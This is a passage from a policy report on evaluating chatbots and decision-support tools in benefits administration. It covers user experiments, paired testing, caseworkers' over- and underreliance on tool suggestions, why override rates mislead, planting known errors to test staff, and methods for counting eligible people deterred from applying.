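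In this kind of audit, the auditor writes the messages. Members of the public may leave out more information, misread the reply or stop too soon. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants each received a scenario and had to decide what to do and name the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine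 or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model chose the right course of action no more often than the comparison group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. When people described the scenario in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and many people then left it out of their final answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that lacked necessary facts. In seven of those, the person supplied more details later.

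Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models date from 2024 and today's are far more capable, so these percentages are a poor guide to a chatbot launched now. The cause of the gap still matters because even an excellent model can't use a fact that the person doesn't mention and isn't asked for. A newer chatbot may ask better questions, but an agency would need to test this with people. Benefits questions could be easier than medical ones because most people know their pay more exactly than they can describe a headache, or harder because few people know that childcare costs might affect the answer.

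Developers sometimes replace human testers with a second language model that plays the user. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well above the rate for real people. How well the simulated patients did on a scenario also didn't predict how well real people did on it. Testing with simulated users is an inexpensive way to catch obvious faults after an update, but it can't establish that a chatbot is safe for the public.

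An agency could copy the design of the medical study. It would give volunteers the details of a household, let them question the chatbot in their own words, and then ask whether they think the household qualifies and what they would do next. Another group, chosen at random, would use the existing website or phone line. Volunteers with a written description may give more complete facts than people who have to recall their own, so the test could still overstate how well the chatbot works. The experiment also wouldn't show whether people in need would act on an answer. That requires evidence from real applicants.

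### Changing one fact at a time

A paired test submits the same applicant twice with one trait changed. The email experiments described earlier used this idea with Latino and white names, but each official saw only one version. A tester can send both versions to the same software system.

If the changed trait should affect the result, the pair tests whether the system applies a rule correctly. Escher and Banovic confirmed the error about children's earnings by re-entering the family with the working 16-year-old and changing only the son's income, to $0. The tool then found the family eligible, which showed that it had been counting his wages.

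If pairs of test cases differ only in a trait that should make no difference, any consistent change in the answers suggests unequal treatment. With a rule-based questionnaire, one pair can be enough to prove a fault. A language model may change its answer by chance, so the auditor needs to test many pairs and examine those where the answers differ.

Suppose an auditor writes 500 eligible cases in two versions with identical facts, one in fluent English and one in the English of someone still learning it. The auditor randomises which version goes first. The system wrongly rejects only the learner's version in 30 pairs and only the fluent version in 10. If writing style had no effect, those 40 pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 450 tests. The system wrongly rejects the learner's version in 20 more cases out of 500, a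 difference of four percentage points.

The auditor has to choose carefully which trait to vary. Immigration status can legally affect eligibility, so a different answer for a non-citizen may be correct. Changing only the name avoids this problem but may miss unequal treatment that depends on how people write. Testing names, dialects and spelling separately would show which of them affects the system's answers.

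It also helps to record how much work each version of the applicant has to do. When a woman listed a man as her husband, Pennsylvania's tool automatically filled in his side of the relationship, but same-sex couples had to enter both sides by hand. Both couples could still get the same eligibility result.

Paired tests can also identify questions that an agency should delete. When people inquired about cash assistance, the Pennsylvania tool asked female household members aged 10 to 60 whether they had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. Escher and Banovic found no rule that made this relevant. They resubmitted 9,074 households in which they estimated that someone had had such an operation, changing the answer to "no", and the results for all five benefits stayed the same. The question collected sensitive information for no apparent purpose, and some women may have closed the page when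 they reached it.

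## Testing whether staff correct the system

Testing a system's answers shows what the public would receive if nobody changed them. Many agencies show the output to an official first, and call the tool advisory because the official decides. The tool's errors do little harm if officials notice and correct them, but if officials accept whatever appears on the screen, the tool is in effect deciding. The override rate, which is the figure agencies are most likely to have, can't show on its own whether officials are catching the errors.

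The test applies only to tools that advise staff. No official saw the chatbot's "probably not" before the woman asking about food costs closed the page, so nobody could correct it.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias leads officials to accept suggestions they should reject. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is ignoring a correct suggestion. Either mistake can lead an official to refuse a benefit to an eligible person. The official may repeat the system's wrong "no", or dismiss its correct advice that the person qualifies under an exception the official has never heard of.

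Checking a suggestion against the rules takes time, so an official with a heavy workload may accept it unread or may not consult the tool. *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken* (2014), a Swedish study of employment offices, found that many caseworkers saw little use in their assessment tool and complained of a lack of time and unclear instructions. Less experienced caseworkers used it more. Local managers believed that staff gave the tool's results more weight than staff reported, so an evaluator should not rely on a manager's description of how a tool is used.

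Accountability also affects whether officials correct the tool. Accepting a suggestion is easier and safer for an official if it takes one click but overriding it requires a written justification. An official who expects to be personally blamed for a bad outcome, whatever the tool suggested, has more reason to trust her own view.

Officials often cannot tell good advice from bad, and this is the hardest cause to remove. They may instead judge advice by whether it matches what they already think. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. Agreement between an official and a tool is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

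### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

The most useful experiment on this question is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). Its participants were 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people decide whether to apply for SNAP food assistance and other programmes. These caseworkers do not rule on claims, but their mistakes could stop eligible people from applying.

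Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions on California's SNAP rules, such as whether a particular client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions reflected errors that government auditors had found in real cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without help and the other 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question.

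Language models had written the suggestions in advance, and the researchers controlled how many were wrong. They used ten levels of chatbot accuracy, from 53%, where a caseworker saw 21 wrong suggestions out of 45, to 100%.

| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, and even the worst raised it by eight. But once the chatbot was about 80% accurate, caseworkers' scores no longer rose as fast as the chatbot's, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying it. Nava, the company whose caseworker chatbot inspired the study, had a product that scored 85% on the study's questions, so its users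 might already be near the plateau.

These averages don't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a right and a wrong suggestion, so they could compare their effects.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |

The researchers report that a wrong suggestion cut accuracy on easy questions by about two-thirds. Most caseworkers would have answered these questions correctly on their own, so they knew enough to reject the suggestion but generally did not. The size of this drop is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but accuracy also fell on medium and hard questions.

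Caseworkers could not tell how good their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and true accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and the chatbot's quality had no noticeable effect on how often they agreed with it. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. Checking the suggestions might have added time, but caseworkers typically spent 37 seconds on a question with a chatbot and 38 without.

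The artificial conditions could have made caseworkers perform worse or better than they would at work. They were asked not to look anything up, though at work they could open the manual, and the researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they had. But nobody had to write a good prompt or deal with a client at the same time. Officials who specialise in SNAP would probably know the rules better than these caseworkers, who cover a dozen or more programmes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a human check can fail even when the person knows the answer, but a poor basis for estimating how often it fails in a particular office.

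### Whether staff trust machines more than people

Experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in the Netherlands seem to suggest otherwise. Participants judged a teacher after seeing a predicted rating and evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

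A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or a person, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. The participants in both experiments were members of the public. A third experiment, with civil servants, again found no automation bias, and no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

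The Dutch and Californian results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine's advice with the same advice from a person, while Gosciak and colleagues compared a machine's advice with no advice. Caseworkers in Los Angeles might have followed a wrong suggestion from a colleague just as readily. The Dutch participants could also see evidence against the prediction, whereas the caseworkers had only their own knowledge to judge a fluent explanation by.

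The comparison with no advice matters more to an evaluator, because a claimant who loses a benefit is no better off if the official would also have believed a human expert. The Dutch design is more useful for choosing a repair, because it suggests that showing officials contrary evidence may help. Selective adherence is also a reason to report results by group, since officials could correct half of all wrong suggestions but far fewer of those that disadvantage a minority.

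### Employment offices where staff had the last word

Poland gave its employment offices a profiling tool in 2014. It used 24 questions to put each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About a third of people were put in the third profile, for which most offices had almost nothing to offer, and they could not appeal the decision. Counsellors could change a person's profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that about half of counsellors had done so at least once, but that counsellors changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

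The procedure discouraged changes. A counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time to form an independent view. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, and the next year most took no more than four minutes. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish tool, argues that research on oversight has focused too much on the limits of human thinking. It found that policy, the organisation of the work, professional standards and the technology also affected whether staff could supervise the system.

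The log of changes did not capture all of the staff's influence, however, because they could also affect the result through the answers they entered. Counsellors asked open questions and then chose from fixed answers that the jobseeker could not see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for a person with no address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile regardless of the automatic score.

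*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes research that found similar variety. The profiling tool was officially advisory for all the clerks, but many treated it as the decision-maker. Others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to what the jobseeker wanted.

Wrong profiles would also have been hard to identify, because the ministry had adjusted the scoring to produce groups of roughly 20%, 60% and 20% and had not tested whether the groups matched what people needed. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the rules on personal data should have been in a statute, and profiling ended the following year. The tribunal did not base its ruling on whether counsellors exercised real judgement.

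Austria's employment service, AMS, developed a model that sorted jobseekers by their estimated chances of finding work, and maintained that its counsellors would make the final decision. The data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, and a court overturned the prohibition that December. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back. The lower court had to examine how far the score determined what counsellors did. Evidence from a test could help answer that question.

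### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no suggestions about eligibility, of which 50 are wrong, and staff override 30. The override rate is 3%, but the results depend on which 30 they change.

| What staff do | Errors corrected | Right suggestions spoiled | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Override 30 wrong suggestions | 30 | 0 | 20 |
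| Override 30 at random | 1.5 on average | 28.5 | 77 |

An office that overrides at random catches only one or two errors and ends up with more wrong results than an office that never intervenes. Two other rates distinguish these offices. The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that staff correct, which is 60% in the second row and 3% in the third. The false override rate is the share of right suggestions that staff change, which is zero in the second row and 3% in the third.

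Staff improve on the system only if they correct more errors than they introduce:

wrong suggestions × catch rate > right suggestions × false override rate

If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 suggestions and staff wrongly change 2% of the 950 correct ones, they introduce 19 errors, so they have to catch more than 19 of the 50 to reduce the total. If a better system made only ten errors in 1,000, the same 2% would introduce about 20, more than staff could remove even by catching all ten. An agency that upgrades its system should therefore test its staff again.

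If evaluators know the system's error rate, the override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors that staff corrected. For example, if the system made 50 errors and staff overrode five results, staff corrected at most 10% of the errors. This limit does not hold if staff also correct results by changing the data they enter, as some Polish counsellors did. A high override rate does not show that staff corrected most errors, because they may have overridden correct results.

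The total can also hide which way staff changed the decisions. If all 30 overrides turn a "yes" into a "no", staff may be protecting public money well, but they are not correcting any wrongful rejections. The agency should count changes from "yes" to "no" separately from changes from "no" to "yes".

### When overrides make matters worse

Sweden's employment service has used such tools for longer than most. According to *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats*, it introduced one in 2012 that caseworkers were supposed to use every time they registered a jobseeker. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* reports that the current tool originated in a 2019 government decision. The tool predicts a person's chances of finding work and recommends either a support programme or an independent job search.

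In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) used records from 2022 to estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the system. Jobseekers book a time rather than a particular caseworker, so whom they meet is largely down to chance. Differences between caseworkers' results are therefore more likely to come from their decisions than from which jobseekers they saw.

The service aims to help the people at greatest risk of long unemployment and to raise employment overall. If caseworkers correctly identify those at greatest risk, the people they leave to search alone should mostly find jobs. The employment rate in that group was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the tool's recommendations, and only one caseworker in five did better than the tool. By departing from the recommendations, caseworkers also reduced employment overall.

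Poor judgement is only part of the explanation. Caseworkers had to give a reason for some departures, and the people whose good job prospects they cited found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably also pursuing aims of their own. The tool recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers partly offset this by placing more people born in Sweden. But employment fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

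Whether this was a mistake depends partly on how much one values equal treatment, which the employment figures do not measure. Eligibility for a benefit is usually easier to judge, because the rules often give one right answer. The Swedish evidence still shows that frequent overrides do not prove that an agency's human check works.

### Ratings that change how closely staff look

A rating can influence an official's decision even if it does not recommend one. From 2015 the UK Home Office used a "streaming" tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Officials made every final decision, but red applications got more scrutiny. The borders inspectorate had raised concerns that the ratings could in practice determine the outcome. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court. The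 Home Office withdrew it in August 2020 without accepting their allegations, so no court ruled on whether officials had corrected it.

An override rate means little for such a tool, because a red rating does not suggest refusing the application. The records can also make the rating look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20% of both green and red applications contain a flaw that would justify refusal. Officials examine red files closely and find every flaw, but they find only a quarter of the flaws in green files. They therefore refuse 20% of red applications and 5% of green ones. Red applications now appear four times as risky, although both groups have the same rate of flaws. If the agency uses those refusals to update its ratings, the next version will repeat the mistake and appear to have more evidence for it.

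When a benefits agency scores claims for extra checks, the score itself can help cause more refusals among high-risk claims than low-risk ones. An evaluator can test for this by hiding the score from officials on a random sample of files, or by having them examine some low-risk and high-risk files equally closely. If the difference in refusals shrinks, the score was contributing to it.

### Scoring the answer that the public receives

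Instead of counting overrides, an agency can check the final result, as the IRS does by scoring recorded calls to its telephone helpline, which added machine assistance for staff over time. Ho and colleagues use the helpline to argue that agencies can rigorously evaluate people and software working together, and should have to do so before relying on AI to administer benefits. In their view, due process requires an agency to know whether a person or an automated system is more likely to wrongly deprive someone of help.

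Scoring calls measures what matters to the caller, who does not care whether the software or the official was at fault. It also allows a fair comparison before and after an agency introduces a tool, provided the questions are similarly difficult.

An accuracy score does not show whether staff correct the software's errors. A helpline could reach the 91.4% accuracy that the IRS reported for 2023 if its software was right that often and staff read out every answer unchanged. It could also reach 91.4% with software that was right only 80% of the time, if staff corrected 57% of the errors and never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The first helpline has no human safeguard, so its accuracy will fall as soon as the software gets worse.

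An agency can distinguish these cases by saving what the software displayed and having reviewers score it separately from what the official told the caller. Reviewers should work out the right answer before they see either, or they may defer to the software too. The sample must include suggestions that staff accepted, because those include the errors staff missed. This takes a lot of reviewing. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, reviewers have to examine about 1,000 cases to find 50 errors.

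### Planting known errors

A cheaper way for an agency to test its staff is to put errors into the system deliberately and count how many they catch. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The Los Angeles experiment was in effect a test of this kind, since the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong.

1. **Prepare cases with known answers.** Invented applicants or altered copies of closed files will do, as long as two experts agree on each answer. No real person's claim should depend on the test.
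2. **Attach wrong suggestions to some of them.** The best source is mistakes that the tool has made in an audit, because staff may easily spot an absurd error and miss a realistic one. For gatekeeping, most of the planted errors should tell an eligible person "no".
3. **Mix the cases into ordinary work.** Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which cases belong to them. The system must stop any letter or payment that a test case would trigger.
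4. **Include right suggestions too.** Otherwise, an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
5. **Give some staff the same cases without suggestions.** Chance should decide who gets which version.

Comparing staff who see suggestions with the group that does not shows why staff miss errors. Suppose officials with the tool catch 30% of the planted errors. If colleagues without it get 75% of the same cases right, the suggestions are leading people away from answers they know, as happened on the easy questions in Los Angeles. The agency might then ask officials to record their own view before they see the suggestion. If colleagues without the tool also get only 30% right, the officials do not know the rule, and training or a link to the exact passage in the manual is more likely to help.

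The planted cases should also vary in what an official must do to notice the error. The mother whose childcare costs bring her income under the limit could appear in two versions. In one, the tool has ignored receipts in her file, so an official who reads the file can catch the mistake. In the other, nobody has asked her about childcare, so the official has to think of the question and contact her. An office may do well on the first version and badly on the second. For the second kind, the agency needs someone to play the applicant.

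Planting more errors makes the result more precise. If staff catch 30 out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 46% and 72%. If they catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. These ranges assume that each case is independent, so testing one official with 50 errors gives much less information about an office than testing 50 officials with one error each.

Planting too many errors at once would distort the test, because staff who keep finding mistakes will start looking for them. Fifty errors spread over several thousand ordinary cases will give a more realistic result than fifty in a week. Managers should also avoid using the scores to punish individuals. An official who fears missing a planted error may override every doubtful suggestion, which would raise the catch rate but harm claimants whose cases the system had judged correctly.

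If staff catch few of the tool's errors, that undermines the claim that it only advises and bears on whether human involvement is meaningful in law. A high catch rate supports the claim only for the cases that officials open. A test of a housing list therefore has to include households ranked too low for staff to review, where they will catch no errors.

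## Estimating how many eligible people never apply

People who never apply have no file, so they are missed by tests that plant errors in files to see whether officials correct the system's mistakes. Approval rates and appeal numbers also leave them out, and can therefore look good because people gave up before applying.

In a 2011 model of complex benefit programmes, the economists Henrik Kleven and Wojciech Kopczuk distinguished eligible people who do not apply from those the agency rejects. An agency can measure wrongful rejections by reviewing refused claims, but this measure may even improve if fewer eligible people apply.

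Suppose 800 out of 1,000 eligible people apply, and the agency wrongly rejects 10% of them, or 80. A new chatbot then deters 200 of the 800 from applying. At the same error rate, the agency wrongly rejects 60 people, and it will probably receive fewer appeals. But the number of eligible people without the benefit has risen from 280 to 460.

### A stable rejection rate while applications tripled

An experiment in Pennsylvania produced this pattern with real applicants. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied 31,888 people aged 60 or over who had Medicaid but not SNAP food assistance, and so were probably poor enough to qualify for SNAP. The researchers randomly divided them into three equal groups. The first group received nothing. The state sent the second a letter saying they were probably eligible and giving a state phone number to call. The third got almost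 the same letter, but their calls went to a non-profit, Benefits Data Trust, whose staff filled in the application and helped collect the documents.

| After nine months | No letter | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Received SNAP | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| Share of applicants rejected | 23% | 27% | 26% |

The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. An official who saw only the files of the people without a letter would have known that the service rejected fewer than a quarter of its applicants, but not that three times as many people would apply if someone told them about the benefit and helped them with the form. The letter and help together brought food assistance to about 1,180 more people per 10,000.

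About 30% of the people who got a letter called the number. Among callers, 60% of those who reached the non-profit applied, compared with 31% of those who had only the state's number. Without help, many people who were interested enough to call still didn't apply. The same may happen with a chatbot that gives a correct answer but offers no further help.

### Random assignment

Methods for counting missing applicants differ mainly in how reliably they can show that the system kept people from applying. Random assignment is the most reliable. The agency randomly assigns each user a version of the tool, then counts how many people in each group apply and how many receive the benefit. It doesn't need to know who is eligible, because two large random groups will contain nearly the same share of eligible people.

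To use this method, the agency needs a way to match users to later claims and two versions that it could defend showing to anyone. It must not give people an answer it knows is wrong, but it could compare a chatbot with the existing web page, or compare the reply "probably not" with one saying that only a claim can settle the question.

Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, ran a trial of this kind in Los Angeles County, where SNAP applicants have to complete an interview. The county chose the interview time without asking applicants and mailed it to them. Over seven months in 2018 and 2019, it refused a third of the applications that arrived through GetCalFresh, Code for America's online service, because of a missed interview, and only 6.5% because the household was ineligible.

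The trial covered 64,798 applications between October 2020 and May 2021. Three-quarters of applicants, chosen at random, received a phone number they could call for an interview whenever it suited them. The county approved 55% of their applications within 30 days, compared with 49% of the others. The gap was 6.2 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the groups. The share approved within five days was 28% for applicants who received the number, twice the 14% for those who didn't.

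After five months, people who had received the number were only 2.2 percentage points more likely to have got SNAP at some stage, because some of the others had applied again or had their cases reopened. The number's lasting effect was probably larger, because anyone who reapplied during the trial went through the draw again, with a 75% chance of getting the number, so part of the comparison group eventually had the same help. In a chatbot trial, the agency can avoid this by keeping returning users on the version they saw first.

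Everyone in the Los Angeles trial had already applied, so it measured claims lost to procedure, as in Missouri, rather than people who never claim. The same design would work one step earlier, with people who have only asked a question.

### Interview dates that should not have mattered

Sometimes an agency has already treated similar people differently, almost at random, without intending an experiment. Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, found such a case in San Francisco, where SNAP recipients had to renew their benefit by the end of a given month. Caseworkers assigned interview dates in order of case number, so some people got a date at the start of the month and others near the end, but everyone had the same deadline.

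In 39,360 renewals, each day's delay lowered the chance of success by 0.38 percentage points. The difference between the earliest and latest dates was 10.6 points, when the average success rate was only 48%. The date could not have affected the result if everyone who failed to renew had become ineligible, so some of them must still have been eligible.

People with late interview dates were no more likely to miss their first interview, but they had less time to arrange another if they did. About three-quarters of those who lost SNAP because of a late date came back, mostly within weeks, while the rest stayed off it for at least a year. The average loss was $550 in benefits over that year.

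An evaluator can look for similar accidents in an advisory system. For example, a chatbot's supplier may have changed the wording of a negative answer for some users before others, or an outage may have sent a day's inquiries to staff. The comparison is reliable only if the two groups were otherwise alike, which they would not be if the agency had sent its difficult cases to staff.

### How many people a trial needs

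Small effects require large trials. Suppose that 60% of people apply after using the current web page, and the agency wants to know whether a chatbot lowers this to 58%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.58, so n is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2436) ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,500. The figure 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance, which is a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference if the tools are equally good, and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

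| Fall in the share who apply | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 60% to 50% | 385 |
| From 60% to 55% | 1,530 |
| From 60% to 58% | 9,500 |
| From 60% to 59% | 37,800 |

A trial with 300 people in each group could easily miss a fall of two percentage points, so a finding of "no significant difference" from a small pilot is weak evidence that a tool is harmless. Detecting a fall of that size would take 19,000 people, whom a service with 100,000 users a year could recruit in about ten weeks.

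The invented example used for the de facto denials formula would also produce a fall of two points, because bad answers stopped 2,000 out of 100,000 users from applying. But if correct answers also led another 1,800 people to apply, the total number of applicants would fall by only 200, or 0.2 points, and a trial would need more than 900,000 people in each group to detect the change. Even a trial that large would measure only the small net loss, not the 2,000 people turned away.

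To deal with this, the agency can ask everyone for the same facts before the draw. If an audit later finds that the tool ignores childcare costs, the agency can compare how many parents with such costs applied in each group. It should choose these subgroups because of a known fault in the rules, not search through dozens until one shows a difference.

Counting applications alone can also mislead, because a good tool reduces the number of ineligible people who apply. Successful claims per 1,000 users are a better main measure. If applications fall but successful claims do not, the tool is probably deterring people who would have been refused.

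### Launching in some places before others

An agency that cannot show different users different versions can introduce a tool in some offices first and compare them with offices that don't have it yet. It needs records from before the launch to check that both groups of offices were following similar trends. The comparison fails if the agency starts with offices whose applications are already falling, or if something else changes in those offices at the same time.

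Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, used this approach to study 118 Social Security offices that closed from 2000 onwards. Staff at these offices helped people apply for disability benefits but did not decide whether applicants qualified medically. After an office closed, people could still apply by telephone or at another office. The researchers compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later.

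Applications fell by 10%, and the number of people who ended up with a benefit fell by 16%. Both effects lasted at least two years. An area that had 100 applications and 55 awards would then have 90 applications and 46 awards, and its approval rate would drop from 55% to 51%. The rate would drop because people with good claims had stopped applying, but an agency might conclude that weaker claims were coming in and tighten its checks.

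The obstacles that caused this were modest. The average wait at the nearest open office rose by about five minutes and the drive by about ten, though the journey by public transport grew by 37 minutes. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to busier offices, only 4% to the longer drive, and the rest to other difficulties of switching to a different office.

In neighbouring areas whose own office had stayed open, applications also fell by 4.6% and awards by 9.3%, probably because those offices had become more crowded. Comparing the areas that lost their office with these neighbours would therefore have understated the harm from the closures. The same could happen in a chatbot study if the tool sends its users to a telephone line that everyone shares.

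The Los Angeles trial allows a rare check on the staggered method, because the county also introduced the flexible interviews in stages across its 31 offices. Giannella and colleagues estimated from the launch timing alone that approvals rose by 5.2 points, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 7.4, compared with the 6.2 points they estimated from random assignment. An agency without a randomised trial would have reached nearly the same answer here, though less precisely.

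### Following up people who got a "no"

An agency can also use a code or a sign-in to link each session with its tool to any claim that follows. This method costs little once the link exists. But people who get a "no" differ from people who get a "yes". If 70% of users apply after a "yes" and 20% after a "no", the tool may not have caused the whole 50-point difference, because many of those who got a "no" were ineligible and may have suspected it already.

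Attempts to link people's first contact to a later application can also miss some matches, which makes it look as if those people gave up. Someone may start on a phone and apply on paper, or a husband may file the claim after his wife has used the chatbot. In Pennsylvania, the service that forwarded calls to the state did not identify every caller, so Finkelstein and Notowidigdo raised their estimate of the share who called from 26.7% to 28.9%.

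Other records can help show whether the people who disappeared were eligible. Homonoff and Somerville matched San Francisco's SNAP renewals to employer-reported wages. Of the people who lost SNAP and stayed off it for a year, 85% had wages below the income limit at renewal, and 58% had no wages at all. Some of them could still have been ineligible, because the wage records left out Social Security and self-employment income. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo explain that an agency cannot determine SNAP eligibility exactly from the data it already holds, because some necessary facts appear only on an application.

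The agency can get around this by drawing a random sample of people the tool turned away, calling them, and having a caseworker help them complete a claim. The formal decision on each claim then shows whether the tool was right. This works only if users have left contact details and agreed to the call.

The main weakness of estimating from a sample is that some people do not answer. Suppose an agency samples 400 people and reaches 240, of whom 24, or 10%, turn out to be eligible. The share for the whole sample could be from 6%, if none of the other 160 are eligible, to 46%, if all of them are. The agency should not assume that the missing 160 resemble the rest, because in Pennsylvania the people who did not respond to the letters appeared poorer and sicker than those who did.

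A callback can establish how many people received a wrong negative, but not how many of them would have applied without it.

### Surveys and population estimates

Surveys can reach people who have never contacted the agency and can suggest reasons for giving up that no record contains. Before the Los Angeles trial, Code for America surveyed people whose applications the county had refused. Respondents described interviews that clashed with work or family duties and were hard to rearrange. Some had not known about the appointment because the only notice came by post. The trial then tested a remedy for this problem.

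Using a survey to count wrong negatives is risky, because someone who believed a chatbot's mistaken answer will tell the interviewer that she is not eligible. The survey should therefore ask about income, household and costs, and the researcher should apply the eligibility rules. Research cited by Jo and colleagues suggests that about half of people eligible for SNAP wrongly believe they are not. A chatbot could correct or confirm that belief, and researchers can't easily tell from a single survey whether a person got it from the chatbot or already held it.

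The weakest method for judging a tool is to compare the number of recipients with an estimate of how many people are eligible. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo quote 2012 figures in which 83% of all eligible people received SNAP, but only 42% of eligible older people did. A gap this wide is a good reason to look for barriers that affect older people, but it doesn't show what those barriers are. The estimate also depends on surveys that don't record some of the facts the rules use to decide eligibility.

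Such estimates are also too coarse to detect the effect of most tools. If a million people in a state are eligible for a benefit and a chatbot causes 1,800 of them to miss out on it, take-up falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary variation in the survey sample could hide a drop that small.

### Whether the people who gave up needed help less

The theory of ordeals predicts that small obstacles mostly deter people who would gain little from a benefit. The four large studies have conflicting results on this.

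| Study | Obstacle | Effect | People lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and Li | Closure of the nearest office | 10% fewer applications, 16% fewer recipients | Mainly people with moderately severe conditions, little schooling and low earnings |
| Homonoff and Somerville | Interview late in the month | Up to 10.6 points fewer renewals | People about as needy as the average recipient |
| Giannella and colleagues | No flexible interview | 6.2 points fewer approvals in 30 days | Emergency cases more than others |
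| Finkelstein and Notowidigdo | No letter or help | 12 points fewer people enrolled | People less poor and less ill than those who enrolled unaided |

Only the Pennsylvania results fit the theory, and they fit it only partly. The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help qualified for smaller benefits and had been in hospital less than those who enrolled unaided. But the 70% who did not call appeared needier than those who did. The letters reached people who open their post and act on it, and outreach that reached the others might have found greater need. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that people underestimate what they would gain from applying, and that needier people underestimate it more.

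The disability results matter most for screening tools. After an office closed, applications fell by 34% among people whom the agency typically refused at first and then approved on appeal, compared with 5% among people it would never have approved and 3% among those with the most severe and lasting conditions. The people in the first group are eligible but look ineligible on a quick review. A tool based on a few questions is likely to rate many of them "probably not" eligible, and they also seem to give up most easily.

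Whether the closures did more harm than good depends on who society thinks should receive the benefit. Deshpande and Li estimate that, by the agency's own standards of severity, the costs were 5.4 times the savings. If only the most severely disabled people deserved support, the savings would have slightly exceeded the costs. A public body is bound by its own eligibility rules, so it can't use the stricter standard to defend a tool that turns away people who qualify.

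In Los Angeles, the additional approvals went entirely to applicants who appeared eligible from the facts on their forms, so making the interview easier did not let in people who should have been refused. *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access* links SNAP records to credit reports and finds that refusals for procedural reasons increased people's debts and overdue payments and lowered their credit scores.

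### How applicants might respond to a chatbot

These four studies show that a letter, a date or a few extra minutes can change who receives a benefit, so a direct "no" from a government chatbot very likely has an effect too. None of the studies tested an AI system, so they cannot show how large that effect is.

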